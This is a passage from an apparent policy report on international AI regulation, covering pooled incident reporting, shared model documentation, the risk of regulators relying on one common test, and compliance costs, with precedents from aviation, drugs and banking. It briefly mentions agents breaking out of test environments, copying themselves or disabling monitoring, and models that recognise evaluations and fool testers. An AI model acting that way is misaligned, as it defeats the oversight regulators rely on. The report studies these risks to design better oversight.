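| Pooled, alert at three reports | 76% | 8% |
| Pooled, alert at four reports | 57% | 2% |

With the original threshold of two reports, the pool would raise a false alarm about once a year. If analysts waited for four, it would still catch more real failures and raise fewer false alarms than the ten separate regulators. So pooling can catch more failures without adding false alarms, provided somebody raises the threshold. These figures are invented, however, and nobody knows the true rates for AI.

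Real reports are also not independent. If a developer reports the same breach in both Brussels and New York, it could look like two incidents, so a pool needs a way to remove duplicates. A flawed update to a popular model might cause failures in every country in the same week, which would make an alert more likely than the formula implies.

Pooling adds least when one developer already sees all the relevant events. Alder receives complaints about its own model from every market, so it may spot a pattern before any regulator does. The pool would then mainly help regulators check whether Alder had told them about it. Pooling adds more when the same weakness appears in models from several companies, or when the reports come from users and victims. Which five countries take part also matters more than the formula implies. If the United States stayed out, the pool could miss many failures inside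 American labs, where agents like the one in the Medicare case run.

### What older reporting systems achieved

Several industries have shared reports of failures for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies of safety-critical industries to work out how the United States could design a reporting system for AI. It is harder to establish how much harm such systems prevent than how they work.

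Wong cited aviation, which also provides the best example. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an approach clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System less than two years later. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes names and cannot punish anyone. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Pilots and other staff now file roughly 100,000 reports a year. Flying has become far safer since 1974, but this can't be credited to reporting alone, because airlines also adopted ground-warning devices, better training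 and better radar over the same period.

The comparison with AI is weakest on anonymity. A report from one of many thousands of pilots is easy to disguise, but only a handful of companies could have filed a detailed report about a frontier agent. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to file, since doing so can spare them a suspension, whereas a company has to consider its customers, its investors and possible lawsuits.

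Medicine offers a closer example of pooling. In 1968, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in many countries, ten countries began pooling reports of suspected side effects through the World Health Organization. The database now holds tens of millions of reports from most of the world. Its main weakness is under-reporting. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94 per cent of side effects went unreported.

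If the same share of AI incidents went unreported, the ten countries together would receive an average of 0.24 reports a quarter instead of 4, and the chance of receiving the two reports needed for an alert would fall from 91 per cent to about 2 per cent. AI reporting may well be more complete, because a few developers with legal duties and automatic logs are easier to supervise than millions of doctors. Still, the calculation suggests that getting more incidents reported could matter more than adding countries.

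Reports of adverse drug reactions lead to action, though often slowly and not everywhere. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-Marketing Withdrawal of 462 Medicinal Products Because of Adverse Drug Reactions*, found that individual case reports were part of the evidence for 71 per cent of withdrawals. But the median delay between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, and fewer than one in ten of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide. Countries that share a warning can still disagree about how to respond. A six-year delay would also be too long for AI models, which developers replace within months.

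Financial regulators have moved faster on deadlines. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to send a first notice within four hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which co-ordinates national financial authorities, published a common reporting format for banks that face several regulators. Both are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on the number or cost of attacks.

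The nearest measured effect comes from US state laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that these laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent on average. This modest benefit comes from warning victims directly, which a confidential report to an AI regulator does not do unless the regulator passes the warning on.

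### Why developers might stay silent

A developer that reports an incident accepts definite costs to avoid a penalty it might never face. In New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a company thinks there is a one in five chance that anyone will find out about an incident, the expected penalty for hiding it the first time is at most $200,000. A large AI company could easily lose more than that from a day of bad publicity. The penalty clause also names only large developers, so Alder, which has too little revenue to count as one, could have a duty to report without facing a stated fine for ignoring it.

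Companies also worry that a report will help someone sue them. actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but calls it doubtful that this will hold in practice. New York's exemption of incident reports from public records requests should reassure developers, but it wouldn't necessarily keep a report out of a lawsuit. Aviation regulators went further by waiving penalties. An AI regulator could do the same for prompt reports of honest mistakes, while keeping penalties for concealment and for the harm itself.

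Confidentiality can keep the lessons of an incident from people who need them. New York's new AI office may pass reports to other government bodies at its discretion, weighing trade secrets and national security, but the law is unclear on whether this includes foreign regulators. The office will publish anonymised totals once a year from January 2028, which is far too slow to warn another developer about an agent that has just escaped its test environment. Qiao and colleagues identify cross-border information exchange and improvement through post-incident reviews as two of the clearest gaps in the 24 countries they assessed.

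Near misses pose a different problem because the law often doesn't require companies to report them. Gomez and colleagues found no duty to report them under either California's law or the EU's. They also found no way to combine related events that are too small to report individually, or to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible. The EU Code calls for near-miss data only as part of a report on a serious incident, so ten near misses of the kind TWA's pilots needed to hear about could go unreported if no accident followed.

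For now, regulators depend partly on public databases. Schwab and colleagues cite 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 the year before. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so the increase could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. Nobody could have learned of the Medicare breach from the database in July, when no journalist and apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about it.

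Agents make small mistakes constantly, so a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm a regulator with trivial reports. A narrower duty would work better. It could apply, for example, whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, copies itself or disables its monitoring, whether or not it causes harm. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches would both have qualified.

Governments may be as reluctant to share as companies. A full account of how an AI agent broke into a network can help an attacker repeat the break-in, and the United States is unlikely to send one to China. Under a binding common minimum, the two countries might exchange only the date, the kind of failure and the fix. That could be enough to warn each other, but analysts would find it harder to tell whether two reports described the same weakness, and there would be more false alarms.

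## What would common documentation achieve?

Model documentation helps regulators interpret incident reports by describing what the model can do and which safeguards its developer promised. If regulators shared a format, they could compare models from different developers more easily, and they would be more likely to notice if a developer gave different regulators conflicting accounts. A model can still be dangerous even if its documentation is complete and well written. Regulators could also disagree about whether a model was safe enough to release, as drug regulators sometimes do when they review the same evidence.

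### Who reads what

A safety framework covers a company's general approach, not one model. Large developers in California must publish theirs, review it at least once a year and justify any material change within 30 days, according to the law's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The EU's Code of Practice also requires a framework, but signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk.

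A model card is a public document that describes one model at release. Some developers publish a system card, which also covers the filters and other software around the model. California requires developers to publish a similar document, called a transparency report, by the day they deploy a new frontier model. A system card can serve as this report if it includes the required information. The deadline matters because developers have sometimes been late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later.

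The confidential technical file contains information that developers would rather keep from competitors. In the EU it consists of two documents. The *Model Documentation Form* covers how the developer built the model. It is fairly short, with a recommended 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on the training process. The safety report, required only for the largest models, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable.

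The EU's AI Office receives the safety report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The Office must request the contents of the form and give a legal basis. Companies that build products on the model get their part of the form automatically. If they need more, the developer should normally answer within 14 days, according to the *Transparency Chapter*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of that part of the Code.

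All of these draw on the test record, which few outsiders look at unless something goes wrong. Under the Code, developers keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on sale. California's duty is much narrower. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years, but this duty doesn't cover records of the tests behind it.

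### What could be common

Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared eight policy frameworks in 2024. Documentation was a common feature, but most of the frameworks gave little detail on what documents should contain. The EU and California have since set their own detailed requirements. The table compares these with the G7's voluntary questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. An asterisk marks Californian duties that apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

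| Item | EU documentation form | EU safety report | California | Hiroshima report | Common or local? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, version, release date | Yes | Versions | Release date | No | Common |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Expected uses | Yes | Whether the company publishes them | Common |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | No | Full results, methods and samples | Summary* | General testing practices | Common summary, EU annex |
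| Outside evaluators | No | Their reports, or why there were none | Extent of their role* | Whether the company uses them | Common |
| Safeguards | No | Full description, with limitations | Steps taken under the framework* | General practices | Common summary, EU annex |
| Reasons for release | No | Full justification | No | Who decides, and how | EU annex |
| Training data | Sources, size, selection | Brief description | No | How the company shares information on sources | EU annex |
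| Training compute | Yes | No | No | No | EU annex |
| Risks from internal use | No | Description of internal use | Separate confidential summary* | No | California annex |

The two EU documents barely overlap. A foreign regulator that received only the documentation form would learn how much energy the training used but nothing about whether the model can help with a cyberattack.

The Hiroshima report is the hardest to fit into a common file because it covers an organisation rather than a particular model. Much of it consists of tick boxes. Two companies could both tick "independent third-party red teaming" (attacks on a model by outside testers) even if one had paid for three days and the other for three months. When the OECD (2026) launched the new version in May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, ranging from OpenAI and Microsoft to a preparatory school and the operator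 of the Paris metro.

The first version of the questionnaire produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. An OECD analysis of 20 of them found very different approaches to identifying risks. The questionnaire could supply a shared section on company governance, but regulators would need other documentation for the model itself.

The easiest way to build a common file is probably to start from the EU's safety report, which is the most detailed, and cut it down for the other jurisdictions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done something similar for safety frameworks. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for both the EU Code and California's law, with a key showing which passages come from which document. It also covers large-scale manipulation, which California's law does not, so a developer could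 put that part in an EU annex.

A technical standard could define the common part of the documentation without tying it to any one jurisdiction. NIST, the US standards agency, has published an early draft towards a voluntary standard for documenting models and datasets. California already requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards, and that requirement would extend to a finished standard. However, a developer could comply by stating that its framework incorporates very little of the standard.

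### One file, three regulators

Suppose Alder's revenue has passed $500 million and its new model has 320 billion parameters and took $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, so Alder now has full duties in both the EU and California. Suppose also that, under a rule invented for this example, a regulator in Tokyo accepts the common file together with a Hiroshima report. The file's one worrying result is that the model completed 47 of 100 cyberattack tasks with its safeguards off, compared with 6 with them on.

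Alder sends the most documentation to Brussels. It provides the full results, an account of how its testers prompted the model, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also explains why it considers the risk acceptable, under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

Even within the EU, Alder needs three versions of its file. If the AI Office requests the documentation form, Alder gives it the amount of compute to two significant figures. A national regulator in Dublin would get only the order of magnitude, $10^{26}$. A business customer would get no compute figure and would learn only that the model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters.

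California gets a summary of the cyber tests, the role of any outside evaluators and the steps Alder took under its safety framework. Because this report is public, Alder can remove the details of the six successful attacks, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. Alder also sends state officials a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. Japan gets the common part plus Alder's answers about governance, staff training and security.

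All three regulators now have the same two figures, 47 and 6, but they use them differently. The EU regulator can examine whether the result crosses one of Alder's risk tiers and whether Alder left a large enough safety margin. California's regulator can check whether Alder followed its own framework, but the state's law sets no maximum score. Japan's regulator can ask Alder questions about the result.

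The copies would soon differ. Under the Code, Alder must update its safety report if something undermines its case for release, and in most circumstances at least every six months for its most capable model. California requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. A year later, EU regulators might have version three while California's still have version one. A common format therefore needs version numbers, a list of changes and a rule that every regulator gets every update to the common part. This would take little work and could prevent a lot of confusion.

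The three offices would also need permission to compare Alder's filings. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what Alder files in Brussels, so without an agreement, officials could compare only the public parts, where Alder is least likely to contradict itself.

### The drug industry's common file

Drug companies used to have the same problem as Alder. To sell a medicine in Europe, Japan and the United States, they had to arrange much the same evidence in three different ways. Regulators and industry groups from the three regions began harmonising technical requirements in 1990, through what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. They agreed on the Common Technical Document in November 2000.

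The format became compulsory in the EU and Japan in July 2003. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strongly recommended it at the time but did not require the electronic version for most new drug applications until 2017. Agreeing on the format took about ten years, and another three passed before any of the regulators required it.

The document has five modules. The first contains each region's own forms and proposed labels. The other four are common to all regions and cover summaries, manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. The table above has roughly the same arrangement, with a common core and an annex for each jurisdiction.

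Drug regulators had agreed on many of the underlying methods by 2000, before they adopted a common format. These included how to test whether a drug stays stable in storage and how to conduct a clinical trial. The format only tells companies where to put their data, not which studies to run. This should worry anyone who wants to copy the drug regulators quickly, because AI regulators would be adopting a format while government testers still get different scores from the same model. Regulators could all have a page headed "cyberattack tests" and still be unable to compare the numbers on it.

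Drug regulators can also reach opposite decisions on the same evidence. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and in December the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing it. Both reviewed the same two main trials, which had conflicting results. US law let the FDA grant accelerated approval because the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The European committee did not think that link had been established. They disagreed partly about the science and partly about how much uncertainty to accept, and a shared format could not have settled either question.

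Such splits are unusual. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2020) looked at 107 applications and found that the two agencies agreed on approval more than 90 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, it was mostly because they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked, or because the company had given them different data. The common format probably explains only part of this agreement, since the agencies also share methods and talk to each other constantly. Both also decide whether a drug can go on sale, whereas most AI regulators make no such decision.

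### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best regular measure of disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from data sources to the effects of a model after release. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

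Part of that fall comes from changes in method. The researchers revised the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, while in 2024 every company had submitted its own report. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

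The details about testing are more useful to a regulator than the averages. Companies tended to publish results for their main models, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, though companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The index appeared in December 2025, before California's law took effect and before the EU could impose fines, so it is best used as a baseline for judging those rules later.

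Safety frameworks score poorly too. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) marked twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. These scores measure what companies promise, not whether they keep their promises.

Evidence on whether companies keep their promises is more limited. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the public conduct of 16 companies with eight commitments they had made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A company with excellent security that it never described in public would also have scored zero, so this is partly another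 measure of disclosure. Checking whether a developer follows its framework properly would require its internal records, which outside researchers rarely see.

### Good writing and safe models

Critics worry that developers can comply with disclosure rules through well-written documents alone. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk, and finds that the Act aligns only partially or vaguely with the ten governance principles used for the assessment. METR designed its template to meet or exceed the requirements of two major sets of rules, but does not believe that it "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

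California's law also gives large developers a reason to promise little, because the state can fine them for failing to follow their own frameworks. If Alder promises to delay any model that completes more than 40 of the 100 cyberattack tasks, releasing this one would break the law, but it could hardly violate a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations". A common file could make this worse, because lawyers for every market would edit the same sentences, and each would have a reason to make them vaguer.

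Outsiders may not check the documentation either. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits by independent assessors, but its successor does not, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) treats documentation and testing as complementary, with documents showing who is responsible for what and tests providing evidence of how a system behaves. By that standard, a safety report without verifiable tests behind it is an incomplete check.

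Supporters reply that a written statement gives the authorities something to enforce. If nothing is on file, Alder can tell one regulator that its safeguards are strong and another that they are experimental, and the regulators can prove little. A false claim in a file can be illegal. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's yearly revenue. The EU's fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover also apply to misleading information supplied in response to a formal request, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

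These penalties deter lying only if someone can detect it. California's law protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report violations to the attorney general, and these employees are the most likely to know that a summary leaves out a bad result. But the law excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and it gives officials no routine right to read what a developer has redacted. The EU's random samples are a better safeguard, because Alder's writers would find it much harder to explain away a transcript of the model breaking into a network than to call 47 successful attacks "moderate".

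Supporters also argue that common documentation makes developers easier to compare, which seems a stronger argument. A regulator that reads one vague framework may not realise what is missing. If it has twelve in the same format, it can see that eleven developers give a threshold for cyberattacks and ask the twelfth why it does not. Common documentation would probably improve safety more through questions like that than through fines, provided the regulator has staff who can understand the answers.

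## Could common rules spread a common mistake?

When several regulators rely on the same test, a flaw in that test can let a dangerous model into all their markets at once. Common rules save money by removing duplicate tests, but a second test can catch a problem that the first one missed. Bank and aviation regulators have both learned this through serious failures, although both cases are more complicated than they first look.

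### The argument and its weak points

The argument is that common rules could spread a mistake because regulators know little about which tests and thresholds work, and common rules make them rely on the same ones. If the common choice is wrong, no regulator is left using a different one that would expose the mistake.

The claim that regulators know little is hard to dispute. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science, and the joint tests by government institutes give little reason to think otherwise.

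Whether regulators end up relying on the same tests depends on what they share. A common threshold has this effect by design. Mutual recognition also has it, because one regulator uses another's result instead of producing its own, but a common incident form does not. In *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, Romano (2019) argues against uniform financial rules but does not object to co-operation. She points out that securities regulators work together across borders without having harmonised their rules.

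The conclusion is a little too strong, because developers, researchers and users also find mistakes. But users find them after release, which may be too late for the worst risks.

Companies also adapt to whatever regulators measure, a problem Romano calls "dynamic uncertainty". If every developer has to pass the same cyberattack test, their engineers will get to know it well, and some may lower their model's score without removing its ability to carry out attacks. The test could then miss more dangers in its third year than in its first. This would be harder to do with several different tests.

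### What a second test is worth

Suppose Alder's new model has a dangerous ability, and three regulators each have a test that misses it 20 per cent of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is $0.2^3 = 0.008$, or 0.8 per cent. If the regulators share a single test, the chance is 20 per cent, 25 times as high.

Independence is a generous assumption, though. Testers read the same papers and borrow the same public tasks, and a model that recognises an evaluation could fool all of them. Suppose that half of the 20 percentage points comes from a shared cause of this kind, which defeats every test whenever it occurs. In the other 90 per cent of cases, each test misses the danger one time in nine, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20 per cent. The chance that all three miss it is then

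$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\frac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101.$$

Having three tests now halves the risk, where before it almost removed it.

Some critical software systems run several separately written programs and take a majority vote, on the assumption that the programs will fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 versions of one program that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. Each version was very reliable, but they failed together far more often than chance would predict. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the errors and concluded that minor differences in how the programs were developed would do little to reduce these shared failures. Three AI institutes that test the same threat in much the same way would probably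 also make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, even if they work separately.

Supporters of a shared test reply that three institutes pooling their experts can build a better test than any of them could alone. In the example, the shared test would beat three overlapping national tests if it missed the danger less than about 10 per cent of the time, which seems achievable when qualified evaluators are scarce. To beat three fully independent tests, it would have to miss the danger less than 0.8 per cent of the time, which does not seem achievable.

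The institutes' 2024 pilot gives some support to both sides. The teams corrected Singapore's low maths score by comparing code, so pooling fixed an error. But if Singapore had been the only country to run the test, nobody would have known the score was too low.

Separate tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models and any regulator can block a release, three regulators using independent tests would together block about 14 per cent of safe models.

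### When a different answer changes anything

These percentages matter only if one regulator's finding can stop or change a release elsewhere. Suppose B finds the ability that A missed but can only keep Alder's model out of its own market. People in A and C are as exposed as before, and an attacker there can still use the model against B. B's finding helps other countries if B can make Alder change the model, if Alder chooses to fix it for everyone, or if A and C learn of the result and act on it.

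Most AI regulators can't stop a release even at home, so separate national tests currently give much less protection than the 0.8 per cent figure suggests. Harmonising them would therefore lose little protection. One exception is the June 2026 export-control directive that CSIS describes, in which one government's decision changed foreign access to two Anthropic models. An EU recall request could also affect access abroad if the developer found it simpler to repair one model than to maintain two.

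The danger of a shared mistake therefore grows as regulators gain power. Regulators that share only wording can make almost no mistakes in common. In a recognition group, a flawed report from one member can let an AI system into every member's market. A binding common minimum would expose the most countries to the same error, although each could still add its own tests.

### The bank rule that favoured mortgages

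The Basel Committee's first accord, in 1988, set how much capital banks needed to absorb losses, based on the risk category of each asset. A bank needed $80 of capital for every $1,000 of corporate loans and $40 for every $1,000 of mortgages. Under later rules that relied on credit ratings, it needed only $16 for every $1,000 of highly rated mortgage-backed securities, so $40 of capital could support either $1,000 of mortgages or $2,500 of these securities.

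Banks bought many of these securities. They also set up vehicles that borrowed short-term, typically to hold such securities. Romano cites figures showing that in early 2007, non-US banks sponsored $412 billion of the $714 billion in dollar-funded vehicles set up by commercial banks. When American borrowers with poor credit began to default, losses and panic spread to banks in many countries. Romano argues that the crisis might have stayed largely within the United States if a common rule had not given banks everywhere the same incentive. She notes that insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, which Basel did not cover, held fewer of these securities on average.

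That comparison is decent evidence that the rule steered banks towards mortgages, but weaker evidence that harmonisation was to blame. At least part of the American mistake came from domestic decisions, since the United States had not finished adopting the second Basel accord when the crisis began, and its regulators had separately decided to let banks rely on credit ratings for these securities.

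Banks also tend to copy each other without encouragement from regulators. *Appreciating diversity*, a paper on banking reform, summarises the reasons: governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together, no bank pays for the extra risk its imitation creates, and managers follow the herd. Romano concedes that banks might have herded anyway, but thinks the rule guided them towards the same choices. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, complain that even the reformed rules, Basel III, ignore the risk of banks being too alike.

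Other critics think differing rules are more dangerous. Buckley and Lupo-Pasini, in *Global Systemic Risk and International Regulatory Coordination*, treat the mismatch between national rules as itself a source of instability. Coffee, in *Extraterritorial Financial Regulation*, gives the example of AIG, an American insurer that took on enormous risks through an unregulated British subsidiary and needed $182.5 billion in US government loans.

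Romano's most useful point for AI is that some common rules are much less likely than others to spread a mistake. A simple leverage ratio sets capital as a share of all assets, whatever they are, so it gives banks no reason to crowd into mortgages. US banks had to meet such a ratio on top of the Basel rules. Romano cites the economist Ashoka Mody, who thinks European banks entered the crisis in worse condition partly because they didn't have to meet one. An AI rule that cleared every model scoring below 40 on one named benchmark would resemble the mortgage rule, because every developer would aim at that benchmark. A duty to investigate cyber risk and justify the conclusion would leave developers more room to reach different answers.

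### The aircraft that Europe approved on American evidence

The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer parallel to a recognition group. Under a 2011 agreement, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) work when approving American aircraft. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA's head told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced his agency's involvement in projects the FAA had approved. Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021) links this trend to pressure for efficiency, which is also the main attraction of recognition for AI.

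Both agencies approved the MAX in March 2017. It had a new software function, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that its original review had focused on the novelties that others had highlighted, such as the engines and cockpit displays, and that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS. After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with members from NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China and the EU. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA, too, had inadequate awareness of MCAS and had delegated a high percentage of approvals to Boeing. The description of MCAS had also been removed from the draft pilots'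 manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully know about the system.

EASA was relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing. An AI recognition group could easily create the same chain, because most rules on evaluating AI let developers assess their own models. If Alder's report left out an ability, A might accept the report and B might then rely on A's decision.

JATR also found a fault in a rule that regulators had harmonised. The rule determines which safety standards apply when a company modifies an old design, and some of the MAX's standards dated from 1967. JATR concluded that the FAA had followed the rule's process, but that the process did not adequately cover how changes add up or interact with other systems and the crew. Its members recommended that the FAA revise the rule together with other authorities, presumably because their rules all had the same gap.

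Regulators' freedom to disagree was useful after the second crash, on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, while the FAA was only notifying airlines about planned changes. EASA did the same on 12 March, and Canada and the United States on 13 March. An agreement to wait for the FAA would have kept the aircraft flying for longer in China and Europe, although the sequence does not prove that the early bans caused the later ones.

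EASA then did its own review of the flight controls, which took about 20 experts about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). It found a separate wiring risk that the original certification should have eliminated. An equally independent review in 2017 might not have caught the flaws in MCAS, because EASA would have started from much the same Boeing documents, without two crashes to guide it.

The MAX is also an exception in an industry with an excellent safety record. JATR's chair put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and regulators achieved this while recognising much of each other's work. Since the MAX crashes, they have continued to recognise each other's work but defer to it less. Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* describes how EASA secured seven further commitments from Boeing while the FAA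 concentrated on immediate safety problems.

### One rulebook, slow to change

A common rule can be right when it is adopted and become wrong later. When the Basel Committee gave mortgages a low risk weight in the 1980s, most mortgages went to borrowers with good credit. By the mid-2000s the same weight covered loans to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising. The committee now has members from 28 jurisdictions and needs broad agreement to change its rules. Its second accord came more than fifteen years after its first. Even the revisions after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised capital requirements, kept the preference for mortgages.

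AI rules will go out of date quickly. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow 64-fold during a three-year negotiation over a new compute threshold. By then the old threshold would cover many ordinary models, and more efficient training might let a dangerous one fall below it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as update the number. Common rules make this harder, because every participating jurisdiction has to agree to a change that a single legislature could make with one amendment.

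Even the EU finds it hard to revise its own AI rules. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU is meant to update the AI Act using evidence from sandboxes (supervised trials), incident reports and regular reviews. Many bodies collect and pass on this evidence, but only the European Commission can adapt the rules in response. An international agreement would add another layer above the Commission.

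A single rulebook also means lobbyists have only one set of rules to influence. At Basel, governments themselves did the lobbying. Romano describes how the definition of core capital came to include deferred tax assets, which helped Japanese banks; mortgage servicing rights, which helped American ones; and minority stakes in other financial firms, which helped French and German ones. She sees little other justification for counting them.

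The same few companies comment on most frontier AI rules. If California, New York and Illinois had negotiated one text, they would probably have dropped the Illinois requirement for outside evaluation, as California and New York each did, and nobody could see how it works in practice. However, a small regulator negotiating alone with a large AI company may be easier to pressure than a group. Coffee adds that opponents of financial reform use calls for harmonisation to delay it, so waiting for a common rule can also serve the industry.

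### Keeping some variety

The easiest remedy is for regulators to share a reporting format but use different test methods, so that they could compare results without all depending on one set of tasks. The methods would have to differ in substance. In the earlier example, a fourth test of the same kind would reduce the chance that every test misses the problem only from 10.1 to 10.0 per cent. Cutting the shared cause from 10 percentage points to 5 would reduce that chance to 5.4 per cent, with three tests that each miss as often as before. So it would help more for A to test the model on a simulated network and B to study how much it helped human attackers than for both to run slightly different versions of A's test.

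Romano would also let countries depart from the common rule with their peers' approval. Her earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, proposes that other members review each departure, monitor its effects and withdraw permission if it increases global risk. For AI, Japan could, for example, replace the group's cyber test with its own for two years and publish how the results compared. The weakness is that the reviewing countries are already committed to the common rule.

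Regulators could also learn from experiments. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted a restriction on short selling for a random selection of shares, found that the harm company managers had predicted did not appear, and changed the rule. A similar trial among frontier AI developers would reveal little, because there are too few of them. But AI regulators have an advantage over financial ones, because they can run two different tests on identical copies of a model.

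An expiry date would force a group to re-examine its common test, say every 18 months. It would also give companies a regular opportunity to lobby for a weaker test, and if the group deadlocked, there could be no test in force. A safer design would end only the duty to recognise results from the old test and keep each country's own requirement to test.

Finally, each regulator needs the right to refuse recognition and run its own test. Random spot checks would catch few dangerous models directly. If B rechecked one in five of A's reports with a partly overlapping test, the share of dangerous models that went undetected would fall only from 20 to about 18 per cent. The checks would be more useful for revealing faults in A's test, which A could then fix for everyone. B could also focus its checks on the most capable models, or on reports that relied mainly on the developer's own evidence.

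A regulator gains little by refusing a report if it can't do the work itself. Few AI regulators could spare 20 experts for 20 months, as EASA did, and a developer might replace its model several times before they finished. A recognition group could make the work manageable if each member kept one speciality, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and always ran its own tests of new models in that area.

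## What would common rules cost, and would they slow innovation?

Common rules would probably save money for developers that already face enforced duties in several markets. They would raise costs for developers that sell in only one market or have faced no enforced duties so far. For the largest developers, compliance probably costs much less than releasing a model late. Regulation has slowed innovation in other industries, sometimes badly, but the clearest damage came from rules that covered huge numbers of small firms or made companies wait years for approval.

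### Four kinds of cost

Paperwork takes up staff time in reading rules, filling in forms and answering regulators, but testing needs people who are harder to find. BSI (2025), a company that certifies AI systems under the EU's AI Act, charges €545 for each extra hour of work on a changed certificate. At that rate, ten evaluators working on Alder's model for four weeks would cost about €870,000, and separate evaluations for five markets about €4.4 million. Specialists in biological weapons might well charge more.

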